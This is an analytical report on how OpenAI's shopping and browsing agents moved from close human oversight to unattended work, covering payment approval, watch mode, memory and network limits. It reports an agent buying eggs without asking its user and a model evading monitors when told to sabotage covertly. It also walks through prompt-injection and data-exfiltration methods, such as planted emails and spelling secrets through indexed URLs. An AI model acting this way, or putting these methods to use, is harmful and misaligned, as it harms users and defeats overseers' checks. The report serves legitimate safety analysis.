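4. The user approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they authorised.
5. The payment network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
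6. The business charges the token, and the charge reaches the real card behind it.

Neither the dot nor the business receives the real card number, so a prompt injection against the dot or a data breach at the business cannot expose it. The token looks much like any other card to the business, so it works with existing checkout pages.

The order of the last three steps matters most for the approval limit. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the network issues the token after the user approves, so a dot that skips the question cannot pay. Operator could skip its question and still buy the eggs, because the model decided whether to ask and the shop already had a card. Wallet's payment system now enforces the approval step, which previously depended on the model's training.

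Face ID and fingerprint scans confirm who is approving a purchase, which a "yes" typed into a chat does not. Someone who broke into a user's ChatGPT account from another computer would presumably fail the check. But a user who approves a purchase without reading the details can still buy the wrong thing, such as shoes in the wrong size.

The guarantee also covers only purchases that go through Wallet. OpenAI says in its announcement that Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, but the check does not cover a card that a shop has on file. A dot can now log in to ordinary websites with a saved password, so it may reach a shop where one click is enough to pay. OpenAI expects a dot to get approval before important actions there too, but the user again relies on the dot to ask.

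### Why OpenAI started small

At launch, Wallet was available only in the United States, to Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with an eligible US-issued card. They could use it only through dots, although the short description attached to OpenAI's announcement also mentions ChatGPT Work and Codex.

OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from real-world use, and much of what it wanted to learn concerned businesses. A website that blocks bots may block a dot by accident, and a fraud filter may decline or cancel an order that the user approved. To a shop, a dot is a program placing orders from a remote computer, which is also how some fraudsters operate.

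OpenAI therefore published a guide for businesses alongside Wallet. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI uses the guide to ask businesses to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated requests so that a website can verify who sent them. OpenAI is also working with four fraud-prevention companies and with the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe.

Some businesses deliberately block agents. In the week of the launch, United Airlines said it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Amazon already prevented them from buying on its site. A user cannot use Wallet to buy a ticket through a dot if the airline blocks it, even if they approve the fare.

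OpenAI extended Wallet to the Plus plan in December but still required approval for each purchase a dot made.

### What OpenAI relaxed

| Product | Who supplies the card details | Who authorises the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | User during a takeover, unless the shop has a stored card | User, when the agent asks |
| Instant Checkout | User, inside ChatGPT | User, by pressing a button |
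| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Nobody, because the task stops | Nobody, because the task stops |
| Cloud browser, current version | Apparently the shop's stored card or a takeover | User, when ChatGPT asks in the chat |
| ChatGPT Wallet | User once, then a token for each purchase | User, with a device security check |

OpenAI softened the rule on entering card details, since Wallet users no longer type them at each new shop. This probably reduces security very little. When users typed the card number themselves, the model didn't see it, and the token hides it from both the model and the shop. Typing it also made users stop at the payment page, and Wallet replaces that pause with a review screen.

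Approval has become stricter in Wallet, because a payment cannot go ahead without it. In the cloud browser, approval works about the same way as it did in 2025. The July ban on payments was stricter than any limit at Operator's launch, and OpenAI dropped it within weeks.

### The plan to let agents spend alone

OpenAI plans to eventually stop requiring approval for each purchase. Its announcement, which Steele quotes, says it expects users "to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time. Users would approve purchases in advance by setting limits on the amount, category or period. OpenAI promised "enhanced safeguards" for this, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. It set no date for the change and had not made it by early December.

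The effect on safety would depend on how the limits are combined. If a user allows purchases of up to $50 each and sets no other limit, a malicious website could trick the agent into making 20 purchases of $50, for a total of $1,000. Adding a monthly limit of $200 would cap the user's losses at $200 a month.

Limits on amount and category work less well when an agent has misunderstood its user. Fowler had no objection to grocery purchases, and perhaps none to the sum in general, but he had not asked the agent to buy eggs. The purchase would still have passed a $50 limit and a groceries-only rule.

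Other companies already offer something similar. In July 2026 the cryptocurrency firm MoonPay launched PayBox, a wallet for users of ChatGPT and its rival Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that PayBox users could restrict an agent to purchases under $100, or have it notify them before it bought anything. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, Axios gave the example of a coding agent that might one day buy computing services by itself within limits set by its user. Such an agent may need to make many tiny purchases in an hour, and scanning a fingerprint for each would be impractical.

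### Criticism and OpenAI's answers

Before Wallet existed, security specialists had doubts about giving agents access to money. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he did not trust any commercially available agent, including dots, with his email or banking details. He feared that someone could exploit the agents or that they might "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do", and he thought companies had rushed them out without enough security. A month earlier, six large banks had warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

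Wallet addresses part of this, because a dot that exceeds its instructions cannot complete a Wallet purchase alone, and an attacker who takes control of the dot cannot read the card number. Wallet does not address Kovetz's concern about email, since a dot with access to a mailbox can still leak its contents.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, made nearly the opposite criticism of Wallet. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argued that requiring approval for every purchase will not and should not last, since an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". The harder problem, in Wagman's view, is what happens once approval is no longer required.

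Wagman imagines a user who gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent stays within the budget, but it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised the spending and every business delivered what the agent ordered, so it is unclear whether the loss should fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, or the airline whose agent extracted worse terms.

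The closest OpenAI comes to an answer is that Wallet purchases keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. Businesses remain responsible for delivery and returns. A defect claim would not help the user in Wagman's example, because the flights are not defective. The record of authorisation may even count against the user, because it is harder to dispute a purchase as unauthorised after approving it with a fingerprint.

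Wagman wants users to be able to give agents both budgets and conditions, such as asking before buying anything nonrefundable. Wagman also wants the industry to decide in advance who pays for which mistakes, perhaps by assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When card companies introduced chips, they similarly made whichever party had failed to adopt the technology liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave each party a strong reason to upgrade.

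The case against approving every purchase is strongest for cheap, repeated ones. If a dot reorders the same paper towels every month, approving the order is most of the work left for the user, and a mistake costs a few dollars. Wagman's own example, a $5,000 holiday, is a good argument for keeping the approval screen, at least for purchases of that size. The dot may save its user several hours of searching, and checking the dates takes only a minute.

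Wagman also worries that an agent whose maker earns money from shops might favour the ones that pay most, and that its user would have no easy way to tell. Constantin cites CNBC reporting that OpenAI is not taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now. Meta, by contrast, hopes that transaction fees will help cover the cost of its free Muse agents, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*.

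Most people do not yet face the choice between approving an agent's payments and delegating them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents. It had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, so the agents' share was about $1 in every $2,000. The $20 million includes only orders that Stripe recorded, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT Wallet to Plus subscribers only after the sales had ended, so the figure is weak evidence of how Wallet's users will behave.

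## Watch mode, memory and network access

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote in the system card that it "may revisit" each of three limits on the agent. Watch mode made the user supervise the agent on sensitive sites. The agent also ran without ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user from earlier conversations, and its terminal could download only a few kinds of material from the internet.

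Watch mode is the only one of these limits for which OpenAI said what the decision would depend on, namely its progress with other protections and what it learned from real use. OpenAI has since left watch mode out of ChatGPT Work and given its newer agents memory. It has not announced a change to the terminal rule, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT Work and dots have a similar rule.

### How watch mode worked

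In Operator, watch mode applied on certain websites where OpenAI thought a mistake could do more harm. OpenAI gave the example of email, where Operator might accidentally share sensitive information. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused the task and showed a warning that the site, identified by name (such as mail.google.com), handled sensitive data. The user could choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task".

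OpenAI did not publish the list of sites or say how long a user could be idle before the software counted them as inactive. The software could only check that someone was there, not that they were paying attention, so a user who kept the page open while reading a newspaper might have passed, at least for a while.

In ChatGPT agent, the rule took effect when the agent used its visual browser in what OpenAI called a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. For example, if the agent looked up a hotel booking in the user's mailbox and then compared train times on a public website, the user had to keep supervising it during the second step. The task paused if the user left the ChatGPT conversation.

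Supervision needed to continue after the agent left the mailbox because the agent might leak information from an email elsewhere. In OpenAI's restaurant example, the agent would find the password reset code in Gmail but leak it on another website, where a rule that covered only Gmail would not have required supervision.

However, OpenAI's watch mode rule applied only to the visual browser, and ChatGPT agent could also read email through a connector, without opening Gmail in that browser. Fetching the reset code that way would not have triggered watch mode.

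### How watching differs from approving

A confirmation requires one decision, while watch mode required attention for as long as the agent was working. If an agent spent ten seconds sorting each of 300 emails, watch mode would require the user to stay for 50 minutes. If the agent had to ask only before deleting a batch of old newsletters, the user could approve the deletion in under a minute and do something else the rest of the time.

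With the extra attention, users could catch problems that the agent would never ask about. The agent does not normally need confirmation to open an email, because opening it changes nothing, but a user might notice it opening a message from their doctor when they had asked it to find a receipt. They could also notice the agent misunderstanding the task long before it reached a step that needed approval.

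Watch mode was weaker than confirmations in one respect, because the agent kept acting while the user watched. If it started to send an email to the wrong address without asking, the user might have only a second or two to notice and stop it. A confirmation held the email until the user answered, so the two limits worked best together.

OpenAI also listed watch mode among its protections against users who ask ChatGPT agent to do harmful things, but did not explain how it would help. A user who wants to send spam will not stop the agent from sending it, so the benefit was probably that the user could not leave the agent to send it unattended.

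### Atlas and the question of email

Atlas kept a form of watch mode. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it said the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". OpenAI no longer named email, its main example for Operator.

Email was clearly covered three months earlier. ChatGPT agent's system card named it, and *The Silent Leap*, from the security company Trend Micro, gave sending an email as an example of a task that required active supervision. The words "such as" could still include email in Atlas, so the change in wording does not prove that OpenAI had removed it.

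In its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for 24 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made agent mode more persistent on tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. Few people would want to watch that, which is weak evidence that Atlas did not require them to. But the agent could have done the same work with its user watching, and OpenAI did not say whether it expected users to watch.

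On most other sites, OpenAI presented supervision in Atlas as optional. According to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to." OpenAI's demonstration included a button to take control and a red one to stop the agent, which are useful to someone who is watching but don't require anyone to watch.

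### Agents that run unattended

The cloud browser has no watch mode, and its tasks continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The lack of watch mode had limited effect when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, because the cloud browser could not sign in to websites. It therefore could not enter the email and bank accounts that had triggered watch mode in ChatGPT agent.

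The more important change came on 25 August, when OpenAI let the cloud browser sign in to some websites. An agent could again work inside private accounts, but OpenAI did not restore the rule that someone had to supervise it there. It presented the fact that users could leave the agent unattended as an advantage.

OpenAI did not announce that it was ending watch mode. Its release notes from August 2025 to October 2026 have no entry about it, and neither do the later entries reproduced in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*. On the ChatGPT agent help page, OpenAI gives no reason for the withdrawal and still lists watch mode among the agent's safeguards, although the agent is no longer available.

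By August 2026, unattended work had become normal across OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), published in April, said these agents could "keep working even when you're not". In May, the company let Codex keep operating some users' Macs after the screen had locked. ChatGPT agent had offered scheduled recurring tasks, but if one opened a signed-in mailbox in the visual browser, watch mode should have paused it until the user arrived.

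Scheduled tasks still have a feature slightly like watch mode. In June 2026, OpenAI said that unattended tasks "may automatically pause after a period of inactivity". It did not connect this to sensitive sites, and the pause may only be meant to stop tasks that people have forgotten.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it automated some of the supervision by adding a monitor for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. If the monitor detects one, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it. Watch mode paused whenever the user went away, even if the agent was doing nothing wrong. The monitor can let such an agent finish, but it can stop only the problems it detects.

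Users can supervise their dot but do not have to. Since 2 December, according to Releasebot, an Activity view has shown them what their dot is working on, what it has finished and what it is monitoring. They can also follow along in the conversation while the dot uses its cloud computer. These features show users more than a confirmation alone would.

OpenAI therefore has published no rule requiring users to supervise the cloud browser on sensitive sites. It advises them to check screenshots and addresses, review sensitive steps and stop a task that goes wrong. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may restrict some actions, so it may have undescribed restrictions for banks or mailboxes. But restricting the agent's actions would not be the same as watch mode, and a duty to watch is hard to reconcile with the promise that users can turn off their phones.

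### A signed-in email account

Email is the best test of the change because OpenAI originally used it to illustrate watch mode. For example, a user might want an agent to find every unanswered message from their landlord and reply to the urgent ones.

With Operator, the user took over the browser to log in to the mailbox, then stayed on the page while the agent searched. If the user stepped away, the search stopped until they returned. Operator was also supposed to ask before sending each reply. ChatGPT agent worked in much the same way in its visual browser, and the user had to keep supervising if it moved to another website to check a clause of the lease.

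With the cloud browser, the user allows the website, signs in through the secure form and can then leave while the agent reads the messages unsupervised. The agent should ask before sending a reply that agrees to a higher rent, but it may not ask before sending one that thanks the landlord for fixing the boiler. This works only if the email provider allows access from the cloud browser, which OpenAI does not guarantee.

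If the user instead connects the mailbox as an app, ChatGPT may by default take low-risk actions there without asking. Sensitive actions still require permission. In its release notes for September 2026, OpenAI gave the example of emailing a training plan to a running partner.

Since August 2026, Plus and Pro users have also been able to set ChatGPT Work to start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, even while they are asleep. OpenAI says that actions requiring approval wait until the user reviews them.

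| | Operator | ChatGPT agent's visual browser | Cloud browser | Task started by a new Gmail message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the mailbox | User logs in during a takeover | User logs in during a takeover | User allows the site and signs in through a form | User connects Gmail once |
| While the agent reads | User stays active and on the page | User stays active and in the conversation | User can leave | User can be away from the start |
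| Before it sends a reply | User approves | User approves | User approves if the rule covers the message | User approves if the action requires it |
| After it moves to another site | OpenAI did not say whether supervision continued | User keeps supervising | User can stay away | User can stay away |

The Gmail trigger also lets other people start the agent. Anyone who knows the user's address can send a message containing planted instructions, and if it matches what the user asked ChatGPT to follow, ChatGPT reads it before the user does. The approval step should still stop the agent from sending the landlord's letters to a stranger, but there may be nobody watching when the agent searches for them.

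### Why ChatGPT agent started without memory

OpenAI turned memory off in ChatGPT agent because a prompt injection could try to extract what was stored there. For example, a user who once asked ChatGPT about a medical condition might later ask the agent to book a hotel. If memory gave the model that medical information, an attacker could plant a web comment telling the agent to type it into a form as a "special request". With memory off, the model would not have the information.

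This protection removed only one source of private information. The agent could still reach email and files through connectors, and it had access to whatever the user put in the request. OpenAI tested separately for attacks that steal information already in the conversation and attacks that make the agent fetch it. ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of attacks on information already in the conversation, which may explain why OpenAI did not want to add a store of personal facts.

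The lack of memory also made the agent less convenient. In its Atlas launch post, OpenAI showed a user asking for "the usual beach-day stuff" before a trip with the children. An agent without memory would have to ask what the usual items were, or work them out from an old order.

OpenAI never announced when it lifted the restriction, but the evidence suggests it did so around the end of 2025. Atlas, released that October, let the agent use browser memories, an optional record of sites the user had visited. The AI Agent Index then described ChatGPT agent as having access to chat history and stored memories. The Index's entry lists GPT-5.1 as an available model but not GPT-5.2, so it was probably written between their releases on 12 November and 11 December.

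The index may be wrong about this. Where it lacks details about the agent, it sometimes assumes that the agent matches ChatGPT as a whole, and it may have done so for memory. If the index is right, the restriction lasted less than five months.

There is better evidence that the newer products use memory. When OpenAI let users text their dots in October 2026, it said that texting shares "the same memory and plugins" as the dot in the ChatGPT app. An agent meant to manage a sales tracker for months could hardly work without memory. ChatGPT Work seems to use memory too, because OpenAI does not offer it in projects that users have closed off from the rest of their account's memory.

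Memory also holds more than it did in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can now draw on past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. In June 2026 OpenAI doubled memory capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers. If an agent had access to all of this, a successful attack could reveal more than the one OpenAI guarded against at launch.

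Users can delete ChatGPT's memories and turn the feature off. In 2025 OpenAI turned memory off in the agent for everyone, including people who had never heard of prompt injection. Now that OpenAI leaves the choice to users, those most likely to turn memory off are people who already know about that risk.

### What the terminal could download

ChatGPT agent could run code in its terminal, for instance to turn a table of figures into a chart. OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access to GET requests for images, certain datasets (such as commonly used official government datasets) and associated information.

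A GET request retrieves something from a website, such as a picture. Other types of request are designed to send data to the website, such as a photograph someone is uploading. Without the limit, a planted instruction could have made the agent write a short program that uploaded a user's file to an attacker. Watch mode might not have helped, because it covered only the visual browser, and a program can send a file without showing anything on a web page.

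Restricting the terminal to GET requests does not by itself prevent data leaks, because a planted instruction can still make the agent hide private data in a web address it requests. OpenAI warns in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that this could happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an embedded image.

This explains why OpenAI also limited what the terminal could fetch. If the terminal can download only from a known government archive, an attacker who can't see that archive's request logs learns nothing. The exception for images is harder to assess, because OpenAI did not say which websites they could come from. It did say that other monitors and filters applied to the terminal.

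### A newer rule for web addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a different protection, which covers web addresses that ChatGPT and its agents load automatically. OpenAI keeps an index of public web pages, compiled by a program that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent can load an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the software either directs the agent to try another website or warns the user, who decides whether to open the link.

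A web address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain private information from it. For example, the index would include a museum's opening-hours page, but not the same address with the user's phone number added.

OpenAI considered allowing only a list of well-known websites but rejected the idea. Many trusted sites can forward a visitor to another address, which an attacker could use to get around the list. A strict list would also produce so many false alarms that people might learn to click through the warnings.

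An attacker could get around the check by publishing 26 harmless-looking pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and waiting for the index to include them. A planted instruction could then make the agent visit the pages in an order that spells out a name. Checking each address separately would not stop this, although other monitoring might. OpenAI promises only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address, and calls it one layer among several.

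A public index is also of little use inside a private account. A page showing an email in someone's mailbox should not be in the index, so an agent working there needs other rules, such as the cloud browser's website permissions.

### Network access in the newer products

OpenAI did not mention the terminal when it described the address check, so it is unclear whether the new rule replaced the old one. In late 2025, the AI Agent Index still listed ChatGPT agent's terminal as having limited network access. Atlas was stricter, because its agent could not run code in the browser or download files. When OpenAI retired Atlas in July 2026, it promised that ChatGPT's own browser would support downloads.

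OpenAI's release notes contain no rule for ChatGPT Work or dots like the one for ChatGPT agent's terminal. OpenAI may well restrict what programs on a dot's cloud computer can send, but without a published rule, users cannot tell whether it kept, relaxed or removed the 2025 limit.

Restricting the terminal may also matter less than it did, because a dot with permission to send email through a connected app can already send data out without using the terminal. Protection against that comes from the user's approval rules and OpenAI's separate check before the dot acts.

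OpenAI offers a stricter optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which it opened to all signed-in users on 4 June 2026. It restricts live web browsing, file downloads and other network functions to make data theft by prompt injection harder. It also restricted agent mode, so anyone who turned it on that June lost some or all of what ChatGPT agent could do. The agent's earlier protection was narrower, applied automatically and let users keep using the agent.

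## OpenAI's reasons for reducing oversight

OpenAI seldom explained why it loosened a particular limit, but it has described the same general approach since Operator's launch. It releases an agent with a lot of human supervision, learns from how people use it, and reduces the supervision as the agent becomes safer.

The published evidence for this approach is uneven. OpenAI's models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, and the company has reported test results for most releases. It has published far less about what it learned from customers or how often users catch a mistake when an agent asks for approval.

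### The argument for asking less of users

When OpenAI launched Operator, it wrote that it was "starting small" to learn from users and would offer the agent more widely "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". It expected this to allow "asynchronous task execution", in which the agent works while the user does something else. OpenAI therefore had unattended agents in mind while it required users to watch Operator on email sites.

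Six months later, OpenAI said in its launch post for ChatGPT agent that it would "continue to adjust the amount of oversight required from the user". It evidently meant reducing oversight, since the stated aim was to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

OpenAI has not set out its argument step by step, but its statements amount to this:

1. Real use reveals failures that testing misses.
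2. OpenAI can use those failures to improve its safeguards.
3. Better safeguards can replace some of the checks that users carry out.
4. An agent that interrupts its user less is more useful.

Interruptions clearly make an agent less useful. It is harder to show that safeguards can replace users' checks, because a new safeguard has to catch the same mistakes as the check it replaces. For example, better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped Operator from buying Fowler's eggs, because no attacker was involved.

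### Prompt-injection results in 2025

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without any protection, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final model, which OpenAI had also trained to resist such attacks, was susceptible in 23%.

That is still about seven of 31 scenarios, although OpenAI's staff found only one truly concerning case when they reviewed the results by hand. The separate monitor caught it, and it occurred on a site where watch mode applied, so the user's supervision was also a protection against the worst attack OpenAI knew about.

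In May 2025, OpenAI reported 20% for the o3 version of Operator. The improvement from 23% equals about one scenario, which is too small to mean much.

The monitor, which OpenAI called the primary defence, did better. It caught 76 of the testers' 77 attacks, a recall of 99%, and Operator did not fall for the one the monitor missed. But OpenAI also disclosed that the monitor's recall had been only 79% until testers discovered new attacks during one session. OpenAI updated the monitor within a day. This is good evidence that the company can fix failures quickly once it knows about them, though it relied on testers to find these.

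For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published separate results for three kinds of attack on the visual browser. The table shows how often each model resisted.

| Type of attack | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of information already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of information the agent must first fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

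ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at resisting both kinds of data theft. In the last row, one attack in three succeeded. These tests covered only the model, without the monitors, confirmations and watch mode that would have stopped some attacks in practice. Still, ChatGPT agent's connectors gave it access to more private data than Operator had, so its weaker resistance to data theft mattered more.

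OpenAI's decisions that July were consistent with its argument. The model had not clearly improved at protecting data, and the company kept watch mode and turned memory off.

### Results since the launch of Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an AI attacker the company had trained to find weaknesses in the Atlas agent. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist this class of attack and released it to all Atlas users.

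OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker model of the same name found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. This makes the 2025 results for Operator and ChatGPT agent look optimistic, since OpenAI had based several of those tests on attacks devised by people.

OpenAI used GPT-Red and its predecessors to train its newer models, and their resistance improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several generations on two sets of known attacks, one arriving through connected apps and the other through search results and other tools:

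| Model | Connected apps | Search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

OpenAI made this progress in about eight months. In August 2026 it added that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the person typing in the chat. Browser agents are mostly at risk from indirect attacks, which come from web pages, emails and files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that the failure rates were higher for indirect attacks.

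GPT-6 Astra narrowed that gap in September. OpenAI reported that it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which was apparently Sol's score. The failure rate therefore fell from about one in 27 attacks to about one in 476.

A less favorable test, run with the security company Gray Swan, used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate computers. An attacker who could make 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Sol had scored 100% on attacks through connected apps, so a perfect score on known attacks evidently does not mean that a model will resist others.

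OpenAI began letting the cloud browser work unsupervised in signed-in accounts on 25 August, nine days before it released Astra. Its flagship model at the time was Sol. OpenAI may have known that a more resistant model was about to arrive, but it did not give this as a reason for the change.

OpenAI tested dots more thoroughly before launch. In each of 100 runs, it sent a dot 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. All 16,600 attacks failed, as did 2,638 further attempts in which the attacker refined its email after each failure.

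Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities because exploiting them typically required a lot of preparation, plus either advanced techniques or a user who had given the dot very permissive instructions. This suggests that the users who ask for the least oversight are also among the easiest to attack.

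OpenAI has since published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, so Astra's scores do not describe its newest model.

### Living with a problem that may never be solved

In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts described the risks as "a feature not a bug", presumably because an agent has to read other people's text to do its job.

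The technology site The Decoder argued that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can fix its models. It concluded that using agents for banking or confidential documents was hard to justify until there was a fix.

The point about responsibility is fair, but an agent does not have to be impossible to fool before it can do sensitive work. Companies already give such work to people who sometimes fall for scams, and they manage the risk by limiting what any one employee can do.

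OpenAI adopted this reasoning in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026). The article described an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025, which worked half the time in a test involving the user's email. OpenAI said that filters for malicious text usually miss attacks this well developed, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. It therefore wanted to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It gave the example of a customer service worker whose employer's software caps the refunds they can issue.

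Limits on the harm an agent can do are a better reason for reducing oversight than a rising test score, because a cap on refunds limits the loss even when the worker issuing them has been completely deceived. Some of OpenAI's newer products follow this principle closely. The bank connection in Finances is read-only, and ChatGPT Wallet cannot pay until the user passes a security check.

Leaving watch mode out of the cloud browser fits the principle less well. Website permissions and confirmations restrict what the agent can do with a signed-in mailbox, but OpenAI has not published any limit on how much of the mailbox it may read.

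### Automated checks in place of people

With Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that applies whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. The company said this takes significant computing power. For dots, OpenAI also adapted a system called Auto-review, in which a second model can block certain actions before they happen.

OpenAI tested the reviewer on records of its employees' dots, each edited to include a forbidden action, such as sending a message the user had not approved. The reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Asking the user helps most in these cases, since the user knows what they meant.

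OpenAI also tested whether mistakes build up over time by giving a dot a series of related tasks and changing what it was allowed to do between them, often without telling it. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% did. OpenAI found no severe violations, but a dot that manages someone's affairs for months will handle far more than ten tasks. Occasionally asking the user a question might prevent this kind of error, whereas better resistance to attackers would not.

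One weakness of automated monitoring is that it relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage and avoid detection, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. These findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide, and a monitor that could see a dot's full record of actions and reasoning almost always caught it. The monitors are probably still useful for ordinary errands, but they became somewhat less dependable in the same few months that OpenAI began to rely on them more.

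### Approval fatigue

Users who receive many approval requests, nearly all harmless, may stop reading them. This problem, called approval fatigue, makes users unreliable supervisors and is the strongest argument for asking them less often.

Operator's prompt-injection monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 298. If a typical task involved 50 screens, a user would see a false alarm about once every six tasks. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, there would be about 34 false alarms for each real attack, and many users would have learned to dismiss the warning long before it was correct.

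OpenAI advised Atlas users to "take a moment to verify" each action before confirming it, but did not report how many do so or how often they catch an error. Without this data, the arguments for and against reducing oversight are both weaker. If users approve almost everything without reading, dropping some confirmations made little difference to safety, but the remaining ones also provide less protection than they appear to.

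As with a dot's standing rules, asking users fewer questions can make them safer if they read the remaining ones more carefully, but the result also depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose a user notices half of an agent's mistakes when it asks about everything, but 90% of its payment mistakes when it asks only about payments. The table shows what the mistakes that get through would cost per year.

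| Mistakes the agent makes in a year | Asks about everything | Asks only about payments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 routine mistakes costing $10 each | $100 | $200 |
| One payment mistake costing $1,000 | $500 | $100 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$300** |
| One more routine mistake, costing $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| **Total including it** | **$1,100** | **$1,300** |

Asking fewer questions halves the total loss as long as the serious mistakes all involve payments. A single serious mistake among the routine actions would reverse that result. The numbers are invented, but such mistakes do occur. The medication reminder for the wrong date looked routine, as did the request for an out-of-office reply that ended in a resignation.

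The case for fewer checks depends on whether OpenAI can tell in advance which actions might be harmful. This is fairly easy for payments, where the amount is on the screen, but much harder for emails, because the same click can send a thank-you note or a confidential file.

In 2025, OpenAI warned Atlas users against broad requests, such as telling an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because such requests make attacks easier. It now markets dots as agents that can pursue broad goals for months. The newer models resist attacks far better, which may justify the change, but a user who followed the earlier advice would find little use for a dot.

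### What OpenAI has published from real use

Learning from use is central to OpenAI's case for starting with strict limits and relaxing them later. When it introduced changes, however, it mostly published results from its own tests:

| Change | Evidence OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|
| New model for Operator, May 2025 | Repeats of the January tests, plus nine data-leak scenarios checked by hand |
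| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Tests of refusals, confirmations and prompt injection, some based on attacks by outside testers |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Tests of the GPT-5.6 models, including confirmations and prompt injection |
| Sign-in for the cloud browser, August 2026 | A description of the new form and the model that checks for phishing |
| Dots, September 2026 | Simulated attacks, tests by human attackers, and records from employees' dots |

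Some of this testing draws on real activity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations to predict how the new model would behave, but it was looking for content such as harassment, not agents' mistakes. For Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and for dots, it replayed 5,000 requests from employees' agents to see how many the automatic reviewer would block. Employees are useful early testers, but they probably understand the product better than most customers and use it more for work than for shopping or personal email.

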